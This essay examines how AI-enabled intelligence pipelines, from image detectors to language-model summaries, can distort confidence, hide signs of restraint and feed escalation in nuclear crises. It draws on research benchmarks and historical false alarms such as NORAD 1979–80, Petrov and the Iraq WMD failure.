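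A single loose system watching one base raises only about one false alarm a year, which is hardly enough to exhaust anyone. But automated analysis makes it possible to watch 50 bases at once, and 50 such systems would produce about one false alarm a week. Betts wrote long before this software existed. It worsens the problem he described by removing the shortage of analysts that used to limit the number of warnings.

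The strategist Michael Handel described the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. If a warning leads a government to reinforce its border and the opponent then calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. Officials may lose faith in a system that worked, and engineers who use the same record to tune the software will raise its confidence threshold in response to a warning that was correct.

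### How the doubt disappears on the way to the leader

A confidence score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If a model labels a thousand vehicles with a confidence of 0.90, about 900 of those labels should be correct. Many models are poorly calibrated, particularly on scenes that differ from their training data.

Even well-calibrated scores lose their value if nobody passes them on. Read as probabilities, the six scores at the missile base imply 4.84 launchers on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six vehicles are launchers is only about one in four. But the map shows six identical symbols. After ordinary edits for brevity, made by people or programs, a summary of the map might read "Six launchers left the base before dawn", and the morning briefing could say "The enemy is dispersing its missiles."

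Long before intelligence analysis was automated, the wording of a warning could hide how likely analysts thought an attack was. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he told the head of the State Department's planning staff he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning chief was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

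Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that matched words to probabilities. "Almost certain" meant about 93 percent, give or take six points, and "probable" meant 75, give or take 12. Kent wanted "possible" used without adjectives, for things whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the precision was bogus and that readers would miss it anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, told CIA readers about a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. Many analysts avoided the difficulty by sounding certain. Kesselman (2008) found in *Verbal Probability Expressions* that the most common estimative word across decades of US intelligence estimates was "will."

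Language models now also translate between numbers and words, and they interpret the words somewhat differently than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a percentage on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models often attach less doubt to "possible" than people do.

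If an analyst writes that an attack is "possible", meaning a bit over one in three, a model might treat that as an even chance and paraphrase it as "about as likely as not". The next reader would have no reason to suspect that the estimate had gone up.

Models also have trouble putting numbers into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of simulated risk estimates. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood, with word choices close to expert usage. It scored only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on the main measure of certainty. The models mostly chose middling certainty phrases, such as "somewhat certain," whatever the numbers were.

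Most of the nine models were small, and a different way of measuring uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, so that result is less damning than it looks. But the distinction the models handled badly is important for warning. A 30 percent chance of attack based on long observation and a 30 percent chance based on one blurred image call for different responses, and a leader who reads "somewhat certain" in both cases can't tell them apart.

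Summaries can also drop qualifiers altogether. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a claim as too broad if it turned a statement about some cases into one about all cases, a past result into a present fact, or a finding into a recommendation. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained such a claim were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts. Asking the models for accuracy did not reliably reduce such claims and in some tests increased them.

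When summarizing abstracts, Anthropic's Claude models did not broaden claims significantly more often than the original texts did, while Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did so in about 70 percent of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee tested no models newer than March 2025, and their findings on medical papers may not carry over to intelligence reports. Still, the three kinds of broadening are easy to imagine in a crisis. A summary could turn "Some units left garrison on Tuesday" into "units are leaving garrison", and then into "forces should prepare for an attack."

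### When the model does not know

A language model also has something like a threshold between answering a question and declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a factual recall test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they lack the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

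The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of holding back, when it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026 it was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 percent gets about 18 wrong and holds back on the other 12, so roughly one in five of the answers it gives is wrong.

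Models answer more questions correctly than they did a year ago. When *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) first appeared, all but three of the models it covered were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best model now answers 79 percent of the questions in a revised version correctly. The test also measures recall without documents to consult, so a model summarising a file of intercepts may guess less often. But the spread from 4 to 59 percent means that when a command replaces one supplier's model with another's, as the Pentagon has been doing, it may also change how often its reports present guesses as fact where evidence is missing.

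Images are a particular weakness for AI models. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published "Humanity's First Exam", a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on tasks such as reading text in pictures and tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses on things that people see easily. However, the best models answer nearly all of the Google questions correctly on a single try, and both tests cover general-purpose models, not detectors built for satellite images. The results matter most when a general-purpose model both interprets an image and describes it, because any visual mistake then reaches the reader in fluent prose.

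### Would displaying the score solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to show leaders the confidence score. It is more honest to report "launcher, 62 percent" than "launcher", and numbers would have immediately revealed the disagreement on Kent's board. A policy brief from CSET recommends that militaries require confidence metrics for AI systems used in decision-making.

It matters which number a warning shows. The 62 percent is the estimated probability that a vehicle is a launcher, not that its government is preparing for war. A hurried reader may confuse the two, especially if a summary puts the figure next to a sentence about an attack. Even a score meant to describe the risk of war will mislead if the developers trained the model on data in which half the cases were attacks and never corrected for the actual rate of attacks.

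Leaders and their advisers also need to handle the number well. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but more so in believing false statements than in rejecting true ones. About two thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

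A random subset of the answers used words such as "likely" instead of percentages, and overconfidence was much the same, so replacing words with numbers does not fix it by itself. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about this bias beforehand did measurably better.

Friedman's results come from quick personal judgements in a survey, and they do not show how officials read a machine's score or what agencies produce after weeks of work. An earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found the analysts underconfident. Officials may also defer to a machine's number more than to their own, which is called automation bias. Friedman's results still suggest that a leader who sees "90 percent" on a screen will probably not add the caution that is missing.

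A track record would be more informative than a score. Probasco and colleagues contrast a system that displays "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that reports how often unrest followed in past cases with the same indicators. The second display shows the user where the number comes from and prompts them to ask how many cases there were. For war between major powers, there may be two or three, or none.

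Agencies could build better records for the more common judgements that underlie a warning, such as whether a convoy was an exercise. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) argues that without scorecards covering many forecasts, people judge forecasters by a few spectacular events, usually failures. It notes that rigorous scoring improved medical practice. According to Friedman, US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted systematic scoring for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism.

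The leader also needs to see the confidence score itself, rather than a phrase like "somewhat certain" in its place. In the study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, giving the models the exact statistics did not improve their choice of words, which suggests that the trouble lay in putting the numbers into words.

A display shows confidence scores only for the items it includes, so an analyst can question a launcher marked 62 percent but not a vehicle that scored 58 percent and never appeared on the map.

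## Why might restraint go unseen while anomalies stand out?

A detector scores only the objects it finds, so an empty firing position gets no confidence score. This makes restraint hard to detect, because restraint often consists of not doing things, such as not calling up reserves or not sending missile units out of their bases. Preparing for war, by contrast, mostly adds vehicles, radio traffic and other activity that software can find.

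Automated analysis could overlook signs of restraint, mistake the general agitation of a crisis for a coordinated build-up, and join scattered reports into a story of hostile intent. Laboratory tests and a well-documented intelligence failure support parts of this account. But no public evidence shows a military system going through the whole sequence, so several of its steps are inferences.

### What an empty site can tell an analyst

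Suppose the four launchers from the imaginary missile base spent a week at firing positions near the border, and this morning's satellite image shows the positions empty. Analysts think it equally likely that the opponent has withdrawn the launchers to ease the crisis or has hidden them in nearby woods. If it withdrew them, the positions are certain to look empty. If it hid them, the positions would look empty 90 percent of the time, and otherwise a fresh track or a badly placed net would give a launcher away. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the opponent withdrew is

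(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The opponent may have given up its forward positions, and the estimate has moved only from 50 percent to 53.

Suppose another image shows launchers back at the home base, with crews unloading their equipment. Analysts would expect to see this sign of a stand-down 70 percent of the time if the opponent had withdrawn, and 10 percent of the time if it had hidden the launchers and parked decoys at the base. Seeing it raises the chance of a withdrawal to 89 percent. But the system can detect this sign only if a satellite is pointed at the home base and the software has a label for what is happening there. A system built to find launchers in the field may meet neither condition.

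The table gives the right estimate in four situations, assuming that checking half of the base halves the chance of seeing the sign.

| Coverage of the home base | Sign of a stand-down | Chance that the opponent withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 53 percent |
| Full | Seen | 89 percent |
| Half | Not seen | 43 percent |
| Full | Not seen | 27 percent |

A summary could truthfully report "no sign of a stand-down" whether the pipeline had checked all of the base, half of it or none. The right estimate would range from 27 to 53 percent across those cases, so the reader needs to know how much was checked.

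Language models often ignore how much a source covers when they interpret what it leaves out. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, asked three small models whether an item existed and gave them lists that did not mention it. When a list covered everything the question asked about, the right answer was "no". When it covered only part, the right answer was "unknown". Without special instructions, the models answered "no" in 37 to 76 percent of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". They did worst when the text only implied that a list was partial, getting at most 28 percent of those cases right. Explicit rules helped, but the main effect of some instructions was to reduce false "no" answers while increasing needless "unknown" answers. When the models had to spell out their reasoning in a fixed form, their first error was most often in describing what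 the evidence covered.

This error hides restraint when an officer asks whether the opponent has pulled back, but it produces false reassurance when the officer asks whether the opponent is preparing an attack.

A program that compares today's image with yesterday's can flag that launchers have left a site. But it would raise the same flag whether they had been withdrawn or had dispersed to fire, and warning staff might well treat the second explanation as more urgent.

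### What drops out of a summary

Evidence of restraint can also disappear later, when a model condenses twenty reports into five sentences and leaves out the report about a brigade returning to barracks. A second model could check the summary, but models are much better at detecting additions to a text than omissions from it.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71 on a 100-point scale that penalises both overlooked lines and wrongly named ones. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested scored nearly 100. Models were worse at finding omissions when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost sentence may be especially hard for them to detect. Marking each gap with a placeholder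 raised scores by 36 percent on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is because a model's attention mechanism links pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to link to.

Those models are now old, but the weakness has persisted. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models check medical notes that each contained one known error, and compared the score for each flawed note with the score for a correct version. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score 50 percent of the time. Eight checker designs did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission.

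All eight designs used one family of models without extended reasoning, although two showed the same imbalance with a second family. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of either, so people are also an imperfect safeguard.

The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of complete ones. Larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 proposed additions to a list more readily than small models did, but was no better at finding the missing items.

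None of these tests used intelligence reports, and none shows that summaries lose reassuring facts more often than alarming ones. That claim is an inference, based mainly on the fact that warning staffs exist to find threats and so have reason to rank reports about threats first.

### When nothing can count as restraint

How much analysts can learn from an empty site also depends on how well they think the opponent hides its launchers. If they believe it hides them perfectly, they would expect the site to look empty whether or not launchers were there, so they learn nothing from the image. If they also believe the opponent would stage a convincing stand-down at the home base, they could not conclude from any image that the launchers had withdrawn.

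American analysts came close to this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq later found that analysts had in effect demanded evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Iraq had deceived them before the 1991 Gulf War, and some now treated contrary information as further concealment. When Iraq said it wanted aluminium tubes for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the postwar investigation concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

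Software did not cause that failure, but a pipeline could preserve a similar assumption if its developers used an opponent's most successful past deceptions to estimate how well that opponent hides things.

Restraint can also be part of a hostile act. After American strikes in 2025, Iran fired at a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. A launch detector would have recorded an attack on an American base, but recognising that the attack was limited took political knowledge. Human analysts did recognise it, so the case illustrates what software might miss but is not evidence that any system did.

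### Why a crisis looks like a coordinated surge

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal and flags departures from it, without needing a label for every object. Nearly all the data comes from peacetime, so the software usually treats peacetime activity as normal. The harmless activity that a crisis brings therefore counts as abnormal, and much of it starts at once, as soldiers lose their leave, ships sail early and ministries work late.

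Suppose a system monitors 500 indicators, such as fuel deliveries and radio traffic, and each has a 1 percent daily chance of a false alarm. The system will average five false alarms a day. Lists of warning indicators are much older than this software; the Soviet Union's Operation RYAN relied on one in the 1980s. But automation makes it practical to check hundreds of items every day.

If general tension raises each false-alarm rate to 3 percent, the average rises to 15 false alarms a day. At the peacetime rate, a day with 15 or more would occur about once every 13 years. An officer who has only the peacetime record for comparison will probably mistake the rise for a coordinated surge.

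The officer's mistake is to consider only calm and war preparations. Suppose real preparations would set off each indicator 3 percent of the time, the same rate as on a tense day without preparations. A count of exactly 15 alerts would then be about 700 times as likely during preparations as on a calm day, but no more likely than on a tense day. The count would be strong evidence that the day wasn't calm, but it couldn't distinguish preparations from tension alone. Knowing which indicators had changed would help more. Cancelled leave fits either explanation, whereas crews taking warheads out of storage fits preparations much better.

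The figures are invented, and no public data show how military anomaly detectors perform in a crisis. Developers could retrain the software on data from tense weeks so that it stops flagging routine agitation. But if the opponent was preparing for war during some of those weeks, the software would learn to treat those preparations as normal too.

### When more pictures look like more activity

The number of alerts also depends on how often someone looks, which has strong historical support from a case without any AI. In spring 2002, US analysts believed they were seeing more shipments at suspected Iraqi chemical weapons sites. Their most important clue was a distinctive tanker truck, the Samarra type, which Iraq had used in moving chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War.

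According to the WMD Commission, the United States expanded its satellite coverage of suspect sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see the new activity. Not all of them fully understood that the coverage had changed. The Al Musayyib barracks, a site central to their case, had no record of regular images from before March, so nobody could know whether the trucks were new. The apparent increase may have come at least partly from the extra pictures. After the war, imagery analysts concluded that the activity at Al Musayyib was ordinary maintenance and logistics.

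Taking more images can make routine activity look like an increase. If tanker trucks visit a depot one day in ten, they will appear on average in 0.3 images a month when three are taken, and in three when 30 are taken. Sightings rise tenfold even though the trucks' routine hasn't changed. Dividing sightings by the number of images gives 10 percent in both cases.

Automation could turn the error into a cycle, in which an alert leads to more satellite passes over a depot, the passes produce more detections, and the detections trigger more alerts. It could also make the error easier to avoid, because software can log every pass and report sightings per image, a correction that the analysts in 2002 could not easily make. It is not publicly known whether military systems do this.

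### One source, many reports

Several symbols on a map can trace back to one intercept, and so can several reports. This is circular reporting, and it can happen when an ally reads a summary of the intercept and sends back a warning based on it.

Suppose each report has a 65 percent chance of being right, and an analyst who has read none of them thinks war preparations are as likely as not. One report of preparations raises the estimate to 65 percent. Three independent reports that agree raise it to about 86 percent. If two of the three are copies of the other, the estimate should still be 65 percent.

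Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the cases in between. If *k* reports have normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent reports they are worth is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With a correlation of 0.5, 15 reports are worth fewer than two independent ones.

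An obvious remedy, telling a language model to count each source only once, can make its estimates worse. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on nearly 3,000 simulated cases whose exact answers they could calculate. When reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates got worse because they ignored useful evidence in the extra reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in those cases, but it did better when the reports were plain copies.

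The right discount therefore depends on how the reports are related. The experiment's prompts supplied that information, but an intelligence staff may not have it, particularly when an ally protects its sources. The same problem affects teams of AI agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less information than three independent agents would.

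People made this error over Iraq as well. Virtually all the US information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission also criticised the president's daily briefing because a steady run of articles on one topic gave an impression of confirmation, even when they all relied on the same source.

False reports were also hard to remove. Material from another known fabricator reached the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, partly because the agencies had no uniform rule for recalling discredited reports. Automated summaries could make recall harder if they repeat a claim without linking to the report it came from.

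### How fragments become a story of intent

A leader with 15 alerts wants to know what they mean. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study of surveillance technology in nuclear crises by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, reviews research finding that people with more information than they can process tend to discard complex or conflicting items and settle for a poorer conclusion to save time. The leader will therefore welcome a short, coherent explanation, which a language model can write in seconds.

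The Iraqi trucks show how a coherent explanation can go wrong. Analysts reasoned that the trucks indicated chemical weapons, that the number of shipments meant Iraq had already deployed the weapons with its forces, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. But the trucks might have been there to supply water or put out fires. If each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all three were right was only about 51 percent. The WMD Commission found that basing one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward had created a false impression of certainty.

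Analysts treated an even smaller fragment as evidence that Iraq might attack the United States. An Iraqi purchasing agent had ordered autopilots for small drones and mapping software that covered the 50 American states. The October 2002 estimate stated that this "strongly suggests" Iraq was looking into using the drones against American targets. The agent said he had not meant to buy maps of the United States. A CIA analyst first thought he was lying, then found that an earlier version of the supplier's website had offered the software in the way he described. Several analysts wanted softer wording, but their concerns reached the director of central intelligence only after the board approving the estimate had met, and "strongly" stayed in. By March 2003, the CIA was telling senior policymakers that the purchase might have been inadvertent.

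In both cases, people wrote the story, and other people could eventually trace it back to a truck or a website. A model that drafts from hundreds of fragments could make the same leaps in reasoning much faster and leave less evidence of them. This is an inference from how such models summarise other texts, including their tendency to drop qualifiers.

The term "synthetic foresight", new in the study of nuclear strategy, takes the worry further. It refers to AI-generated scenarios of the future that leaders may start to treat as predictions. The argument proposes three mechanisms:

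- **Normalisation.** If a model keeps generating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements near Taiwan, planners may come to treat that response as a standard case, however unlikely it is. Human analysts have often had the opposite habit, avoiding forecasts of rare disasters because such forecasts usually turn out wrong.
- **Misattributed intent.** The software gives an ambiguous act a definite meaning. Fuel convoys and road closures near a missile unit become "escalatory, high confidence", although they also fit an annual exercise.
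- **Feedback.** Each government acts on its own system's forecast, and the other government's system treats those actions as confirmation.

The case for these mechanisms draws on past intelligence failures and on two fictional scenarios written with help from ChatGPT and other language models. In the first, set in 2028, an American system estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. American commanders disperse their aircraft, and a Chinese system then estimates a 91 percent chance of an American strike. China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95 percent. American officers suggest that China may only be signalling, but the plot requires them to lose the argument.

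Fiction like this can help planners look for weak points in their procedures, but it can't show how likely the sequence is or whether real officers would give in so easily. One proposed explanation for why models may produce alarming output is that they learn from writing about war, which focuses on escalation because a crisis that subsides leaves less to write about. This is plausible, and experiments with simulated crises test it better than stories do. Staff can also ask the same model for the most innocent explanation of the evidence, but this depends on someone thinking to ask.

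### The precaution loop

Suppose a leader reads a report that the opponent may be preparing an attack, and only half believes it. Doing nothing still feels dangerous, so the leader raises readiness, orders more surveillance flights and consults allies. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, points out that leaders often need less confidence to respond to events than to interpret them. They may therefore take visible precautions before they understand what the opponent is doing.

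The opponent's software then flags those precautions as departures from normal, and its leaders take precautions of their own, which set off more alerts on the first side. Every detection in this loop could be correct, in that the aircraft really did disperse and the missile units did leave their bases.

The loop is a faster version of the security dilemma that Jervis described in 1978. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) defines inadvertent escalation as a state doing something it considers harmless that crosses a line its opponent considers important. He expects digital technology to speed up action and reaction and leave less time for de-escalation. His argument is theoretical, and he does not measure the effect.

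Even gathering intelligence can look like a threat. A surveillance drone near a missile base may be checking for signs of an attack or finding targets for one, and the country below can't easily tell which. Hersman and colleagues write that North Korea might treat any American reconnaissance in its airspace as a danger to its nuclear missiles if it thought the United States could track and destroy them. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone that it said had entered its airspace, a claim US officials disputed. The United States reportedly planned strikes in response, but the president called them off at the last minute. Hersman and colleagues also say surveillance can be stabilising, since it can confirm a government's assurances that it does not intend to attack.

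Better detection could worsen the escalation loop, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose each side answers every precaution it notices with one of its own. If one side begins with ten precautions and each side notices 60 percent of what the other does, the replies number 6, 3.6, 2.2 and so on, for a total of 25 precautions including the first ten. If better software raises the share they notice to 90 percent, the total is 100. Acts of restraint could slow the process, but only if the other side notices them. A pipeline that catches 90 percent of deployments but few withdrawals would mostly report activity that prompts escalation.

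Real leaders do not respond so mechanically. Brezhnev, for example, opposed escalation in 1973. RSIS accepts that past false alarms do not show that AI will produce similar crises, so we can still only infer that the software contributes to the loop.

RSIS suggests that before acting on an AI-enabled warning, leaders ask whether others will see the response, whether they can reverse it if the assessment changes, whether it will create commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it will close off options before they understand the situation. A government can call its analysts back from leave without the opponent noticing, whereas dispersing bombers is likely to show up in satellite images. But quiet measures do less to protect the bombers if the warning is right.

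## What do past false alarms show?

Warning systems raised false alarms long before they used AI, and declassified records show how several of these alarms happened. In most cases a machine or its operators misjudged an object, such as a missile or an aircraft. The closest precedent for today's software is Operation RYAN, a 1980s programme in which Soviet intelligence tried to judge from many small signs whether the West intended to attack.

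Past cases can't show how often AI will cause such errors, because there are few of them and the machines were much simpler. None of the five nuclear scares below led to nuclear war, but that is weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, the chance of all five ending safely would still have been about one in three.

### A training tape and a faulty chip

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) combined data from missile-warning satellites and radars. It passed the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated such an attack.

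Tension with Moscow was low, so officers were sceptical from the start. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that they reviewed the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither source showed an attack. They dismissed the warning in about six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Ten interceptors took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

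The next year's alarms came from a hardware fault. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. According to Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), SAC's duty controller then ordered bomber crews to start their engines, the display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and a Pentagon display later showed submarine-launched ones. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo to President Carter.

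Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the attack data differed between command posts. SAC's crews shut down their engines, but an airborne command post in the Pacific had already prepared for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

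NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that its lines were working. They had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. The chip was in the equipment that turned the results of the sensor analysis into messages, not in the computer that did the analysis, and nobody at NORAD could see what the messages contained. A language model that summarises a sound assessment can introduce an error at the same point, after the analysts have finished.

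On June 6 the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had already changed its software to recognise a repeat, but the updated software did not identify the error immediately. NORAD later added an error check and a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

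The officers had plenty of practice dismissing alarms. Command posts held a conference whenever a sensor picked up something that needed explaining, or when someone reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. Hart and Goldwater report how many of these conferences were held.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
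| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The command posts therefore evaluated a possible threat about once every four days, and none was an attack. Two of the four threat assessments involved real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two came from the tape and the chip.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the 1980 false alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had corrected the machines at every step. Time reported that Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said he was disturbed by a "complacency about handling" false alarms. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began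 in the confusion after a false alarm.

The 1980 error was easy to spot because it was crude. The 1979 tape was realistic, so officers needed the independent sensors to tell that the attack wasn't real. A language model's mistakes are usually plausible too, and officers can't use sensors to check a judgement about an adversary's intentions.

### A satellite alarm and a scientific rocket

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very poor because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to respond. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of land-based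 missiles. Soviet leaders might have had at most ten of those minutes to choose a response.

Petrov judged the alarm false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The usual explanation is that the satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes his decision as a breach of protocol.

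Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who call for a "human in the loop" have someone like Petrov in mind. But the outcome depended on who was on duty. Petrov later said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. He also assumed that any American attack would be enormous, so his reasoning would have misled him if the United States had launched a limited strike of a few missiles.

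On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, even though relations with the West were fairly good. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was open for a few minutes before the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks earlier, a rare case of a government sending reassurance in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Experts disagree about how close Russia came to a response.

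### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code.

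At that moment the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf. The Vincennes's captain had only a few minutes to decide, because the airliner was in the air for about seven. The captain of a nearby frigate had decided that the plane was not a threat, but this did not prevent the error. The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked and that the crew, under stress, had probably distorted its data to fit the attack they expected.

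The Vincennes case shows that accurate data may not help if people have to search for it. The ship's large displays showed where the plane was but not its altitude, which the crew had to read from a smaller screen.

Many Iranians believed that the United States had shot down the airliner on purpose. Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think this belief contributed to that decision. If they are right, Iran's leaders took a mistake for a credible signal of American resolve.

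### Operation RYAN's computer model

RYAN is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls RYAN the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. Its two parts, a computer model of the balance of power and a worldwide search for signs of a coming attack, are easy to confuse.

The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It held 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo is said to have received monthly reports. The board did not know what the individual items were, so their weights are also unknown.

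The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The KGB's experts considered 60 safe and preferred 70, but in 1984 the score was 45. The critical threshold was 40, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The KGB model's score measured relative strength. The KGB inferred intentions from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. A slump in the Soviet economy could therefore lower the score toward the threshold even if nothing had changed in Washington, and an American assurance of peaceful intentions would probably not have raised it. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. It found no evidence that the score was tied to any war plan, and it could not tell how much the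 score influenced the Politburo.

### How the KGB chose its indicators

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war. A special KGB institute had until November to write the first instructions for officers abroad, and some of those officers thought the instructions were poor because the deadlines were rushed. CIA (1997) links the programme to memories of 1941, when Hitler's invasion surprised the Soviet Union.

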